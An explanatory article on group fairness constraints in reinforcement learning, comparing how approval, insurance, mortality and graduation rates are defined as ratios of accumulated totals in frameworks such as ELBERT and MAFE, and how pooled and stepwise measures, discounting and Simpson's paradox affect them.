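# Fairness constraints on approval, insurance and graduation rates in reinforcement learning

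## Decisions made in sequence and fairness between groups

Many fairness requirements concern a rate, such as the share of loan applicants a bank approves, of people an insurer covers, or of students who graduate from a college. They usually require that the rate not differ much between groups, for example between women and men or between Black and white applicants. A fairness constraint builds this requirement into the training of a decision-making program, so that training searches for profitable decision rules only among those that keep the groups' rates close.

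Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning for making decisions in sequence, where earlier decisions affect the conditions for later ones. Research on fairness in this setting mostly uses lending as its example. A bank decides on one loan application after another. A borrower's credit score rises if they repay and falls if they default, and they return to the bank with the new score.

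### The lender as a Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of such a process is the Markov decision process, which Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024) apply to a bank in *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making*. The *state* $s_t$ is the situation at time step $t$, in this case the applicants' credit scores. The *action* $a_t$ is the bank's decision to approve or reject. After each action the bank receives a *reward* $R(s_t, a_t)$, a number representing its profit, which can be negative if a borrower defaults. The state then changes at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action, so a loan granted today can alter the scores of future applicants. A *policy*, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, one policy is to approve only applicants with scores above 650, and another is to approve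 those applicants and flip a coin for each of the rest.

"Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action. So if an old default still affects a person's chance of repaying, whoever builds the model has to include it in the state.

One complete run of the process, from its start to its end, is an *episode*. In a simulation it might be 100 rounds of lending. The rewards in an episode add up to its *return*. Applicants and repayments vary by chance, so the measure of a policy is the average over all the episodes it could produce, its *expected return*:

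$$\eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is that average when the bank follows policy $\pi$. The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a profit of 100 dollars ten steps ahead counts as about 35 dollars now. At $\gamma = 0$, only the current reward counts. The sum runs to infinity for convenience, and if the episode ends, all later rewards are zero.

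A reinforcement learning program tries actions, records the rewards and adjusts its policy toward a higher expected return. The search is manageable because a sum comes apart easily. Write $V^\pi(s)$ for the expected return from state $s$ onward. It equals the reward expected now plus the discounted value of wherever the process goes next:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[R(s_t, a_t) + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t = s\right]$$

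This is the Bellman equation, which lets a program evaluate a decision from one step of experience plus an estimate of the rest, without waiting for the episode to end. A *constrained* Markov decision process also limits other totals of the same kind, such as total losses from default.

These formulas contain no term for who gets the loans. As Reuel and Ma point out in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a program that maximizes long-term reward for one objective does not necessarily account for fairness to groups or individuals. If unequal lending is more profitable, a bank that trains its program only on profit will lend unequally.

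### Two ways to compare groups at a single decision

Group fairness is a statistical measure of how evenly a decision rule spreads benefits and burdens among groups, and does not describe how the rule treats any particular applicant. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) discusses two versions that recur in later work. Let $G$ be the applicant's group (0 or 1), let $\hat{Y} = 1$ mean that the bank approves the loan, and let $Y = 1$ mean that the applicant would repay it.

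*Demographic parity* requires the bank to approve the same share of each group:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid G = 0) = \Pr(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid G = 1)$$

*Equal opportunity*, which Hardt and his co-authors proposed as a replacement, makes the same comparison only among people who would repay:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid G = 0, Y = 1) = \Pr(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid G = 1, Y = 1)$$

The quantity on each side of the second formula is the *true positive rate*, the share of good borrowers who get a loan.

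In an invented example, group 0 sends in 200 loan applications, of which 150 would end in repayment, and group 1 sends in 100, of which 50 would. A bank with perfect foresight approves only the applicants who would repay, so its approval rates are 75% and 50%. This satisfies equal opportunity, because every applicant who would repay is approved in both groups, but it violates demographic parity, because the approval rates differ. To satisfy parity at 75%, the bank would have to lend to at least 25 people in group 1 who would default.

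Following earlier work by Dwork and others, Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. First, when repayment rates differ between groups, parity rules out even perfectly accurate decisions. Second, a bank can satisfy parity while choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. They note that this can happen without ill intent when the bank has little data about one of the groups.

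Equal opportunity is hard to apply in practice because it requires knowing $Y$. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, stress that a bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. It has the least data on groups that it or other banks refused in the past. A true positive rate calculated only from granted loans leaves out applicants who would have repaid but were refused, the people the criterion is supposed to protect.

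Both criteria compare rates, and each rate divides one count of people by another, either approvals by applications or approved good borrowers by all good borrowers. Xu and colleagues put several other fairness criteria in the same form. In a sequence of decisions, the decision-maker can receive the two counts step by step alongside the profit, as *numerator and denominator rewards*. But the criteria themselves are static, meaning they describe one batch of decisions on one fixed population.

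### How a fair rule can do harm over time

A rule that raises a group's loan approval rate may harm some of the group's members, because some of the added loans may end in default, which leaves a borrower worse off than getting no loan.

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked this out for a single round of lending. In their model a borrower with credit score $x$ repays with probability $\rho(x)$. Repayment adds $c_+$ points to the score and default changes it by $c_-$, a negative number, so the expected change is

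$$\Delta(x) = c_+\rho(x) + c_-(1 - \rho(x))$$

Refused applicants keep their scores, so the change in a group's average score is the sum of $\Delta(x)$ over the members who receive loans, divided by the size of the whole group. If the bank lends from the top score downward, the first loans go to people who almost certainly repay, and the group's average rises. Further down, each extra loan lowers the average, and if the bank continues far enough, the average falls below its starting value. Liu and colleagues call that last region *active harm*.

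An ordinary profit-seeking bank tends to stop well before this point, because its loss from a default is usually larger, relative to its gain from a repayment, than the borrower's. In their simulation, a borrower's score rises by 75 points after a repayment and falls by 150 after a default, so a loan helps the borrower on average when the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repayment, so a loan is profitable only when that chance is above 80%. Any loan the bank wants to make can therefore be expected to help the borrower.

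Demographic parity breaks this link. The bank must approve both groups at the same rate. If one group is much larger, most of the money is at stake there, so the shared rate ends up near the one that is profitable for the bank in that group. If the smaller group has lower scores, the same rate can mean lending to people whose chance of repaying is, say, one half and whose scores would fall by 37.5 points on average.

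Liu and colleagues tested whether this happens with realistic score distributions, using a sample of 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 in which white borrowers were 82% of the population and Black borrowers 18%. When the bank's loss on a default was four times its gain on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of the Black group. Profit maximization and equal opportunity did not, and they had similar effects on that group. When the loss was ten times the gain, the bank lent more cautiously to everybody and no rule caused active harm.

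So the result depends a good deal on the settings. The scores and repayment rates are real data, but the 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and the model stops after one round. Liu and colleagues prove that equal opportunity can also lead a bank to lend too much to the disadvantaged group, that it harms this group in some populations where parity helps, and that it can even make the bank lend the group less than it would if it sought only profit. They also find that both constraints have more room to help if the bank systematically underestimates the disadvantaged group's scores, because it then lends that group too little to begin with.

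In *Fairness is not Static* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues extended the lending model beyond one round, using a set of simulation tools from Google. *ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020) describes the experiment, which compared a simulated bank that maximized profit with one that did so subject to equal true positive rates at every step (equal opportunity). Over 100 steps, the equal-opportunity bank sometimes used a lower threshold for group 2, which had started with lower credit scores, and so gave it significantly more loans. Group 2 also had more defaults, and the credit gap between the groups ended up wider than under the profit-maximizing bank. Liu and colleagues had shown that equal opportunity could lead to this kind of overlending. Whether group 2 was worse off depends on whether one measures credit scores or access to loans.

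In the same simulations, equal true positive rates at every step did not produce equal true positive rates over the whole run. Suppose a bank approves 50% of good borrowers in both groups in year one, and 90% in both groups in year two. If group 1 has 100 good borrowers in the first year and 900 in the second, the bank approves 86% of them over the two years. If group 2 has 900 and then 100, the bank approves only 54%. This is called Simpson's paradox, and it can arise whenever the mix of applicants shifts over time, and lending itself changes that mix.

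Feedback can also work in favor of fairness. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) starts from a similar model and examines when a fairer policy is also better for the lender, once each policy has changed the population it serves. A loan to an applicant exactly at the bank's break-even point costs the bank nothing on average today, and if the applicant repays, the bank has a better customer tomorrow. Suppose that accepting such applicants from the disadvantaged group leaves them, on average, cheaper for the bank to serve than refusing them would. If fairness means improving the position of the worse-off group, the paper proves that giving fairness little or no weight is never the best choice, because some fairer policy does at least as well for both the bank and that group, and strictly better for one of them. If fairness means closing the gap between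 groups, the result requires further conditions, because a bank can close the gap by refusing people in the better-off group, and the losses from that may outweigh the gains.

A bank that measures its success by the accuracy of its decisions can gain when borrowers default, since a person whose score has fallen sharply is easy to classify correctly. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore warn that an improvement for the lender is not evidence that borrowers are doing better.

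Whether a fairness rule helps or harms depends on what happens after the decision, so an obvious response is to have a program plan for those consequences, with fairness over the whole episode as part of its goal. Reinforcement learning does this kind of planning, but it maximizes a sum of rewards. An approval rate over an episode is one sum divided by another, so the Bellman equation does not apply to it directly.

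## Writing a rate as a ratio of two accumulated totals

An approval rate is total approvals divided by total applications. Each total is a sum over time steps, so the Bellman equation applies to both. A program can therefore treat them as separate returns and divide at the end.

After every action, the simulation returns two numbers for each group alongside the profit. One is a numerator reward $N_{g,t}$, such as the number of loans the bank approves for group $g$ at step $t$. The other is a denominator reward $D_{g,t}$, such as the number of applications from that group. The group's rate over the episode is

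$$q_g = \frac{\sum_t N_{g,t}}{\sum_t D_{g,t}}$$

If the bank approves 1 of 100 applications at one step and 9 of 10 at the next, the *pooled rate* is 10/110, or about 9%. A stepwise rate would instead start from the separate rates of 1% and 90%.

"Reward" is a technical label that also covers bad outcomes in the numerator, such as deaths and defaults. A designer who wants fewer of them puts a minus sign in front of the rate.

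### Supply and demand, and component functions

Two frameworks with an author in common, Furong Huang of the University of Maryland, use this construction under different names. Xu and colleagues call the numerator reward *group supply*, $S_g(s_t, a_t)$, and the denominator reward *group demand*, $D_g(s_t, a_t)$. Adding both to a Markov decision process gives what they call a Supply-Demand Markov decision process. Replacing the profit in the formula for the expected return with group supply and group demand gives, respectively, the expected total supply, $\eta_g^S(\pi)$, and the expected total demand, $\eta_g^D(\pi)$, under a policy $\pi$. Their quotient, $\eta_g^S(\pi)/\eta_g^D(\pi)$, is the group's *Long-term Benefit Rate*, and the framework is called Equal Long-term Benefit Rate, or ELBERT. If the process lasts a single step, the quotient is the ordinary rate for one batch of decisions,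 so the static fairness criteria are special cases.

The measure predates ELBERT. As Xu and colleagues note, D'Amour and colleagues had already used it to evaluate simulated lending, and three members of that team had used it in a 2019 study of disease control. Those studies defined the rate separately for each case, while ELBERT makes it part of the decision process so that a training method can work with it.

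The other framework comes from *MAFE* (Multi-Agent Fair Environments) by Lazri, Nakra and colleagues (2025). *MAFE* presents three simulations, of lending, healthcare and higher education, in which several decision-makers, such as an insurer and a hospital, act on the same population. At each step, a *component function* returns a list of raw quantities, mostly counts, instead of the single reward an ordinary simulation would return. For a hospital trying to reduce deaths, the list could contain the number of deaths and the population size. For a government planner comparing regions A and B, it could contain the number of deaths and the population size for each region.

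Lazri and colleagues return counts because a rate alone omits the number of people behind it. If mortality is 2% at one step and 10% at the next, the rate over both steps depends on how many people there were at each. With the counts, a researcher can compute either a pooled or a stepwise rate.

Each rate for the whole population takes two numbers per step, and each comparison between groups takes two per group. The lending simulation compares two groups on three measures, so it needs 12 numbers, and the healthcare simulation needs 24 when it compares four regions on three measures. The paper's general formula for more than two groups appears to contain an indexing error. As written, it reuses the first group's denominator as the second group's numerator, but each group needs its own numerator and denominator.

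In ELBERT, group supply and demand depend only on the current state and action, while MAFE's component functions take the whole history of observations and actions as input. A graduation rate, for example, requires the size of a class that enrolled years ago, so in ELBERT the designer has to store that number in the state. The two formulations can then return the same counts. A more substantial difference is that ELBERT divides one expected total by another, while MAFE divides the totals within each episode and then averages the ratios over episodes, which can give a different number.

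### The rates in the three simulations

The table gives the two quantities behind each MAFE rate. The simulations record them at every step, separately for each group. The groups are advantaged and disadvantaged people in lending and education, and four geographic regions in healthcare.

| Simulation | Rate | Numerator | Denominator | Unit of the denominator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | Approval | Applications the bank approves | Loan applications | Events |
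| Lending | Default | Loans that end in default | Loans that end, by repayment or default | Events |
| Healthcare | Insured | People with insurance | All people in the region | Person-steps |
| Healthcare | Incidence | People who fall ill | People healthy at the start of the step | Person-steps |
| Healthcare | Mortality, per illness | Deaths | Illnesses that end, by recovery or death | Events |
| Healthcare | Mortality, per person | Deaths | All people in the region | Person-steps |
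| Education | University admission | Applicants who enter university | Applicants | Events |
| Education | Graduation | Students who graduate | Initial size of the class now graduating | Cohort |
| Lending | Average waiting time | Steps waited by people who now receive their loan | People who now receive their loan | Events |
| Education | Average salary | Sum of all salaries | People in work | Person-steps |

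Mortality appears twice because the paper defines it in two ways. The education simulation tracks graduation separately for undergraduate, master's and doctoral degrees. Lazri and colleagues describe the starting class as "undergraduate" in all three cases, presumably by mistake, since a master's graduation rate depends on the number of students who began a master's.

### What the denominator counts

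An approval rate counts applications rather than people. In the MAFE lending simulation, refused applicants return to the population and can apply again. Suppose a bank approves half of the applications from each of two groups of 100 people. In group 0, everyone applies once and 50 people get a loan. In group 1, the 50 people refused the first time all apply again, and 25 of them succeed. The approval rates are 50/100 and 75/150, so both are 50%, although 75 people in group 1 have a loan and only 50 in group 0. To measure the share of people with a loan, a designer has to count each person once, so the simulation needs a record of who has applied before.

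The insured rate counts *person-steps*, each of which is one person observed for one time step. Someone who has insurance for 30 steps out of 100 adds 30 to the numerator and 100 to the denominator. A rate of 50% can therefore mean that half the people had insurance throughout, or that everyone had it half the time. In the published MAFE experiments, people accept or refuse an insurance offer for six steps at a time, so each decision counts for six person-steps.

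Incidence also has person-steps in the denominator, but its numerator counts events, in this case new illnesses. It measures how fast people fall ill, so its size depends on the length of a step. If 2% of healthy people fall ill each month, about 22% of those healthy in January will fall ill at least once by the end of the year, so incidence would be 2% in a simulation with monthly steps and about 22% in one with yearly steps. A limit on the gap in incidence between regions therefore has to account for step length. The insured rate doesn't depend on step length in this way, because shorter steps increase both of its totals in the same proportion.

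A graduation rate follows a *cohort*, a class of students who start together. Suppose 100 students enroll, 85 remain in the second year, 70 in the third and 60 in the fourth, and those 60 graduate. In the final year the simulation records 60 graduates and an initial class size of 100, so the rate is 60%. Students who left still count in the denominator. If the denominator were instead the sum of each year's enrollment, it would be 315 and the rate would be 19%. That rate would also drop if a degree took longer, even if just as many students finished.

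Average waiting time and average salary have the same structure as the other rates, but unlike proportions, they have units and can be far larger than 1. A maximum gap of 0.05 is reasonable for approval rates, whereas for salaries in dollars it would allow a difference of only five cents. In one set of experiments, Lazri and colleagues divided such gaps by the sum of the groups' averages to put them on a common scale. Waits of four and six steps then give a gap of 2/10, or 0.2.

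### Fairness criteria as pairs of counts

Demographic parity and equal opportunity each need one numerator and one denominator per group. *Equalized odds*, a stricter criterion that Hardt and colleagues introduced together with equal opportunity, needs two such pairs per group because it requires equal approval rates across groups both among applicants who would repay and among those who would default.

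The bank in the earlier example has 200 applications from group 0, of which 150 would end in repayment, and 100 from group 1, of which 50 would. Suppose it approves 120 group 0 applicants who would repay and 10 who would default, and 40 group 1 applicants who would repay and 20 who would default.

| Criterion | Numerator | Denominator | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Approvals | Applications | 130/200 = 65% | 60/100 = 60% |
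| Equal opportunity | Approvals of people who would repay | Applicants who would repay | 120/150 = 80% | 40/50 = 80% |
| Equalized odds, additional pair | Approvals of people who would default | Applicants who would default | 10/50 = 20% | 20/50 = 40% |
| Accuracy parity | Correct decisions | All decisions | 160/200 = 80% | 70/100 = 70% |

This bank satisfies equal opportunity. It violates equalized odds, because it approves bad risks twice as often in group 1.

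Xu and colleagues list equalized odds and accuracy parity among the criteria that fit their framework. For equalized odds, the designer has to keep the two pairs separate and limit two gaps. Adding the numerators gives all approvals, and adding the denominators gives all applications, so merging the pairs would produce the rate that demographic parity compares.

Even with totals accumulated over time, a real bank cannot fill in the equal opportunity row of the table, because it doesn't know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A simulation can determine this for every applicant. A bank can calculate MAFE's default rate from its own records, because that rate covers only loans it granted. Comparing default rates between groups resembles another static criterion, *predictive parity*, which requires that the same share of approved applicants repay in each group. In the example,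 10 of 130 approved borrowers default in group 0 (8%) and 20 of 60 in group 1 (33%). These rates leave out applicants who would have repaid but were refused.

### Groups with no applicants

If nobody from a group applies during an episode, the group's approval rate is zero divided by zero. Pooling makes this less common, since one application at any point in the episode is enough to define the rate, while a stepwise rate needs one at every step. It is rarer still in ELBERT, where expected demand is zero only if no possible episode under the policy includes an application from that group.

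A program that computes rates from single episodes needs a rule for episodes in which a group has no applicants. It can leave the group out of the comparison, which with two groups means recording no gap. Or it can add a small constant to every denominator, as programmers often do to avoid division by zero. The missing group's rate is then 0%, as if the bank had refused all its members, and if the other group's rate is 60%, the program records a gap of 60 percentage points. Leaving the group out is reasonable when it is absent by chance, but a poor choice when people have stopped applying because of earlier refusals, since the comparison then ignores the people the bank's decisions drove away.

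Very small denominators cause a related problem. If group 0 has an approval rate of 50% and group 1 has a single applicant, the gap is 50 percentage points whether the bank approves that applicant or not. A penalty for that gap gives the program no information about which decision is fairer.

### Cases still open when the episode ends

MAFE's graduation rate excludes students who are still enrolled when an episode ends, because a class enters the denominator only when it reaches graduation. Adding students to the denominator when they enroll would instead count everyone who has not finished by the end of the episode as a failure.

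Suppose a class of 100 enrolls every year for ten years, a degree takes four years, and 60 students in each class graduate. By the end of year ten, seven classes have finished. MAFE's method counts only these classes and gives 420/700, or 60%. Counting students when they enroll gives 420/1,000, or 42%, only because the episode stops before the last three classes finish.

MAFE's method is clearly better in this example, but it has a weakness when an episode ends early. In the education simulation, the episode stops if the university can no longer pay its staff. If that happens after year five, two classes have finished, and the rate is 120/200, still 60%. This leaves out the 300 students in the other three classes, who have lost their university. Counting students at enrollment gives 120/500, or 24%. If the university fails after year three, no class has finished, and MAFE's rate is undefined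 because it divides zero by zero.

A default rate that counts only ended loans is biased upward at first, because loans can default before they can be repaid. In MAFE, a borrower defaults after falling more than 10% behind on payments for at least two steps in a row, while a loan ends in repayment only when it reaches its full term. Suppose a bank grants 100 loans of 36 steps each, and 10 borrowers default within the first 12 steps. At step 12, only those 10 loans have ended, so the default rate is 100%. The rate falls to 10% at step 36, when the other 90 loans have been repaid.

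This bias matters less in a long episode, because most loans have time to finish. Lazri and colleagues run the lending simulation for up to 400 steps, but an episode also stops if the bank goes bankrupt, and many good loans may still be open then. The bias can also differ between groups. If one group has only recently begun to receive loans, its ended loans will include too many defaults, and it will look riskier than it is. A designer can correct for this by stopping new loans and then running the simulation until the open ones have ended.

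### Deaths per illness and deaths per person

In their main text, Lazri and colleagues divide deaths by the population, but in their healthcare appendix they divide deaths by the number of illnesses that end. Both definitions are legitimate, and they can rank regions in opposite orders.

Suppose regions A and B have 1,000 people each. During one step, 100 illnesses end in A, 10 of them in death, and 20 end in B, 4 of them in death. Mortality per illness is 10% in A and 20% in B. Mortality per person is 1% in A and 0.4% in B. A planner who wants to help the region with higher mortality would choose B if mortality is measured per illness and A if it is measured per person.

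Deaths per illness mainly reflect what happens after people fall ill, such as how long they wait for a hospital bed. Deaths per person also reflect how many people fall ill. In the MAFE healthcare simulation, insurance and public health spending reduce the risk of illness. Successful prevention lowers deaths per person, but it may not lower deaths per illness, because preventing an illness removes a case from the denominator and possibly a death from the numerator.

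The population definition also produces very small numbers. Over 100 steps, 1,000 people add 100,000 to the denominator, so 50 deaths give a mortality rate of 0.05%. If a designer adds this to an insured rate of about 60% with equal weight, halving the deaths improves the sum as much as raising the insured rate by 0.025 percentage points.

### Discounting

The definitions in both frameworks allow a discount factor, which applies to the numerator and the denominator alike:

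$$q_g = \frac{\sum_t \gamma^t N_{g,t}}{\sum_t \gamma^t D_{g,t}}$$

It may seem that the discounting would cancel out, and it does if the approval rate is the same at every step. Otherwise it can change the result a great deal. Suppose a bank approves 10 of 100 applications at step 0 and 90 of 100 at step 50. Without discounting the rate is 100/200, or 0.50. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything at step 50 shrinks by $0.95^{50} \approx 0.077$, and the rate is

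$$\frac{10 + 0.077 \times 90}{100 + 0.077 \times 100} \approx \frac{16.9}{107.7} \approx 0.16$$

The discounted rate is a weighted average of the rates at each step, with weights $\gamma^t D_{g,t}$. An applicant at step 50 has one thirteenth the weight of an applicant at step 0, so the early refusals dominate the average. A discount factor of 0.99 reduces the weight of later applicants less and gives a rate of about 0.40.

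Suppose the bank treats a second group in the opposite order, approving 90 of 100 applications at step 0 and 10 of 100 at step 50. Over the episode, it approves half of each group's applications, but the discounted rates are 0.16 and 0.84, a gap of more than 68 percentage points. Discounting can also hide a gap that opens late. If applications arrive at a steady pace and the discount factor is 0.95, everything after the first 100 steps has less than 1% of the total weight. In a 400-step lending episode, a bank could treat the groups equally for the first 100 steps and very unequally afterwards, and the discounted gap would stay close to zero.

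Discounting profit makes sense because money earned sooner can earn interest. It is harder to justify giving applicants less weight because they applied later. Xu and colleagues criticize stepwise rates for weighting members of the same group differently depending on when they apply, but their own definition also does this whenever the discount factor is below 1. One justification for discounting applicants is that the lending program might shut down. If it has a 5% chance of doing so after every step, a discount factor of 0.95 weights each step by the probability that the program is still running.

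Discounting causes a further distortion when the two counts are recorded at different times. If the denominator counts students at enrollment and the numerator counts them at graduation four steps later, a discount factor of 0.95 per step shrinks the numerator by 19% relative to the denominator, and a true graduation rate of 60% appears as 49%. MAFE's cohort method avoids this because it records both counts at graduation.

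Lazri and colleagues include the discount factor in their general definitions but omit it from the formulas for individual rates. The totals are still finite because their episodes end. A designer can therefore discount the profit but not the counts. However, undiscounted totals over a long episode are harder to estimate because chance events at every step affect them in full.

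## One rate for the whole episode or a comparison at every step

With both counts recorded at every step, a designer can compare the groups once, using their totals, or separately at each step. For two groups, the pooled gap is

$$\left|\frac{\sum_t N_{0,t}}{\sum_t D_{0,t}} - \frac{\sum_t N_{1,t}}{\sum_t D_{1,t}}\right|$$

A stepwise measure begins with each group's rate at each step, $q_{g,t} = N_{g,t}/D_{g,t}$, and adds up the differences:

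$$\sum_t d(q_{0,t},\, q_{1,t})$$

Here $d$ can be the plain difference $q_{0,t} - q_{1,t}$, its absolute value or its square. With the plain difference, a gap that favors one group cancels a later gap that favors the other, which doesn't happen with the absolute value or the square.

ELBERT uses the pooled gap, and so do Lazri and colleagues in their own experiments. Xu and colleagues argue for it with an example. At the first step, a bank refuses its only blue applicant and all 100 red applicants. At the second, it approves all 100 blue applicants and the only red one. Both groups have an approval rate of 0% at the first step and 100% at the second, so every stepwise measure is zero. But over the two steps, the bank has approved 100 of 101 blue applicants and 1 of 101 red applicants, a pooled gap of 99/101, or about 98 percentage points.

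Now let the bank give red's one approval to somebody in the first step instead, and refuse the lone red applicant in the second. Red still has 1 approval out of 101, but the stepwise measures change a great deal:

| Measure | Red's approval at step 2 | Red's approval at step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled gap | 99/101 | 99/101 |
| Sum of plain differences, blue minus red | 0 | 0.99 |
| Sum of absolute differences | 0 | 1.01 |
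| Sum of squared differences | 0 | 1.0001 |

### The argument from unequal weights

Xu and colleagues conclude that stepwise measures discriminate by time. They assume that members of a group should count equally whenever they apply, but a stepwise rate weights each person by one divided by the number of applicants from their group at that step. With 100 red applicants at the first step and one at the second, each has a weight of 1/100 at the first step and 1 at the second. A bank that tries to reduce the stepwise gap will therefore give red's one loan to the applicant at the second step, and the 100 earlier applicants lose out because so many applied at the same step.

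The arithmetic is correct, but the example mixes two effects. If the bank refuses the only red applicant while approving all 100 blue ones, it treats people who apply at the same time very differently. Some people would call that less fair than refusing everyone at the first step, and the stepwise measure reflects this judgment. In a cleaner example, the bank would approve every blue applicant at both steps. One loan to a red applicant would then narrow the gap by 1 percentage point at the first step and by 100 points at the second, and the difference would come only from the number of red applicants.

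The premise of equal weight is a moral claim, and it competes with another reasonable principle, that a bank should treat the groups alike at any given time. In the original example the bank does this, and the whole pooled gap comes from when people applied. If the bank had no money to lend in the first month, the red applicants were unlucky. If it knew that most red applicants would come that month, the same decisions would be a way to shut them out without treating any two people who applied at the same time differently. The early refusals may also explain why only one red applicant appears at the second step, in which case the bank caused the shift in the pool.

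A bank can satisfy both principles here, but at a price. If it approves a share $p_1$ of each group at the first step and $p_2$ at the second, the stepwise gaps are zero and the pooled gap is

$$\frac{99}{101}\,|p_2 - p_1|$$

Both gaps are zero only if the bank approves the same share of applicants at both steps, even when it has more money or better applicants at one of them.

Stepwise measures also require a rate for each group at every step, and a group with no applicants has none. In the lending experiments of Xu and colleagues, applicants arrive one at a time, so one of the two groups is always missing a rate. A designer would have to merge steps into longer periods to compare the groups, and the measured gap would depend on the length of those periods. In the red and blue example, merging the two steps changes the gap from zero to 99/101. The pooled gap similarly depends on the length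 of the episode.

### The measures that Xu and colleagues criticize

Xu and colleagues attribute stepwise measures to three earlier papers and describe one of them accurately, at least in its standard example. In that paper, *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023) give every step a disparity score between 0 and 1, add the scores without discounting and limit the expected total. Their standard example of a disparity is the squared difference in approval rates. Because the limit applies only to the total, the bank can have larger gaps at some steps than at others. A limit of 0.1 over ten steps allows a gap of 10 percentage points at every step, or a gap of about 32 points at one step and none at the other nine.

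A disparity measure can also describe the population instead of the decisions, for example as the difference between groups in the share who would repay a loan. Yin and colleagues include such measures because a bank can equalize approvals today while the gap in ability to repay widens. The objection about unequal weights mostly doesn't apply to these measures, because they compare whole groups and do not count applicants.

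The second paper, *Towards Return Parity in Markov Decision Processes* by Chi, Shen and colleagues (2021), limits the difference between the groups' expected discounted returns. The reward can be anything, and in their experiments it reflects how satisfied users are with recommendations. It is a rate only if the designer defines it as one, as in their policing example, where the reward is the number of crimes the police discover in a period divided by the number the program predicted. Xu and colleagues' description fits that example because the return adds up ratios from separate periods. The constraint compares districts only after adding these ratios, so a period that favors one district can cancel a period that favors the other. If the reward is a plain count of approvals, no step involves division.

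Chi and colleagues also prove that equal returns can be impossible. If one group starts in a state that yields a reward, the other starts in a state that yields none, and no action can move anyone between the two states, no policy can make the groups' returns equal.

Xu and colleagues' description fits the third paper poorly. *Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) follows individuals through time and gives each person an *agent reward* at every step, such as 1 for a loan offer and 0 otherwise. Its version of demographic parity requires the discounted average of this reward to be the same for both groups. Each group keeps the same members throughout, so the denominator of its rate is constant, and averaging the rates from each step gives the same result as pooling them.

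In the red and blue example, suppose that each group has 101 members, that the model follows all of them for both steps, and that people who are not applying receive 0. Ignoring discounting, the average agent reward is 100/202 for blue and 1/202 for red, a gap of 49 percentage points. Xu and colleagues calculate a gap of zero for this measure. Moving red's approval to the first step changes nothing, which is the property they want. The measure of Wen and colleagues does not account for the number of applications, so a group whose members rarely apply will have a low average even if the bank approves every application.

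Wen and colleagues tested their approach in a simulation in which a refusal could reduce an applicant's ability to repay later loans. A program that ignored such effects learned unfair policies. Another, designed for the worst possible changes in the population, learned fair policies that performed poorly for the bank.

A fourth approach, which Xu and colleagues do not discuss, is the strictest. Deng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, maximize total reward over an episode while requiring demographic parity or equal opportunity at every step. A gap at one step cannot offset a gap at another, and there is no budget for violations. The drawback is that the bank cannot lend more to one group for a while, even if doing so would help that group catch up.

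In the basic model of Deng and colleagues, the decision-maker decides on every individual at every step. Demographic parity at each step then guarantees demographic parity over the episode, because each group stays the same size. D'Amour and colleagues showed in simulations that equal opportunity gives no such guarantee. The number of people who would repay can change differently in each group.

### When pool sizes shift

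A pooled rate weights each step by its share of the group's applications. In the red and blue example, the first step has a weight of 1/101 for blue and 100/101 for red. Such differences can make the pooled gap point in the opposite direction from the gap at every step:

| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 1/10 = 10% | 20/100 = 20% |
| Step 2 | 80/100 = 80% | 9/10 = 90% |
| Pooled | 81/110 = 74% | 29/110 = 26% |

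The bank's approval rate is 10 percentage points higher for red applicants than for blue ones at both steps, yet 47 points lower for red applicants overall. To close the overall gap by approving more red applicants, the bank would need 52 more approvals. Only one red applicant is left to approve at step 2, so at least 51 of those approvals would have to come from step 1. The bank would then be approving at least 71% of red applicants at that step, compared with 10% of blue ones.

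This is the full form of Simpson's paradox, and its best-known example comes from graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. According to *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022), the university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants in the fall of 1973, but the disadvantage for women largely disappeared when admission rates were compared within each department. Men had applied more often to departments with high admission rates. Whether the overall gap is unfair depends on whether the choice of department is an acceptable reason for it. A bank with a gap in its approval rates faces the same question about the date of application.

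Prost, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness*, found the same conflict in a deployed recommender system. Groups of items could look disadvantaged when compared user by user and advantaged across all users, or the reverse. Prost and colleagues regard both comparisons as legitimate and suggest removing the influence of the mix of users by reweighting the data so that both groups have the same mix. For lending, this would mean averaging the stepwise differences with weights common to both groups, such as each step's share of all applications. As *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) explains, Simpson's paradox is mathematically impossible when the weights are equal. In the table above, red would be 10 points ahead. But in Xu and colleagues' example the difference would be zero, because common weights remove every effect of timing, including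 one that the bank has caused.

A *fairness shield* is a program that watches another program's decisions and overrides some of them to keep a gap within a limit. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) shows that keeping the gap within the limit in each period also keeps the pooled gap within it if both groups have equally many applicants in every period. Without this condition, the pooled gap can be close to 1, its maximum. In the paper's counterexample, which has the same structure as the red and blue one, the pooled gap is $1 - 2/T$ for periods of $T$ decisions, or 99/101 when $T = 101$.

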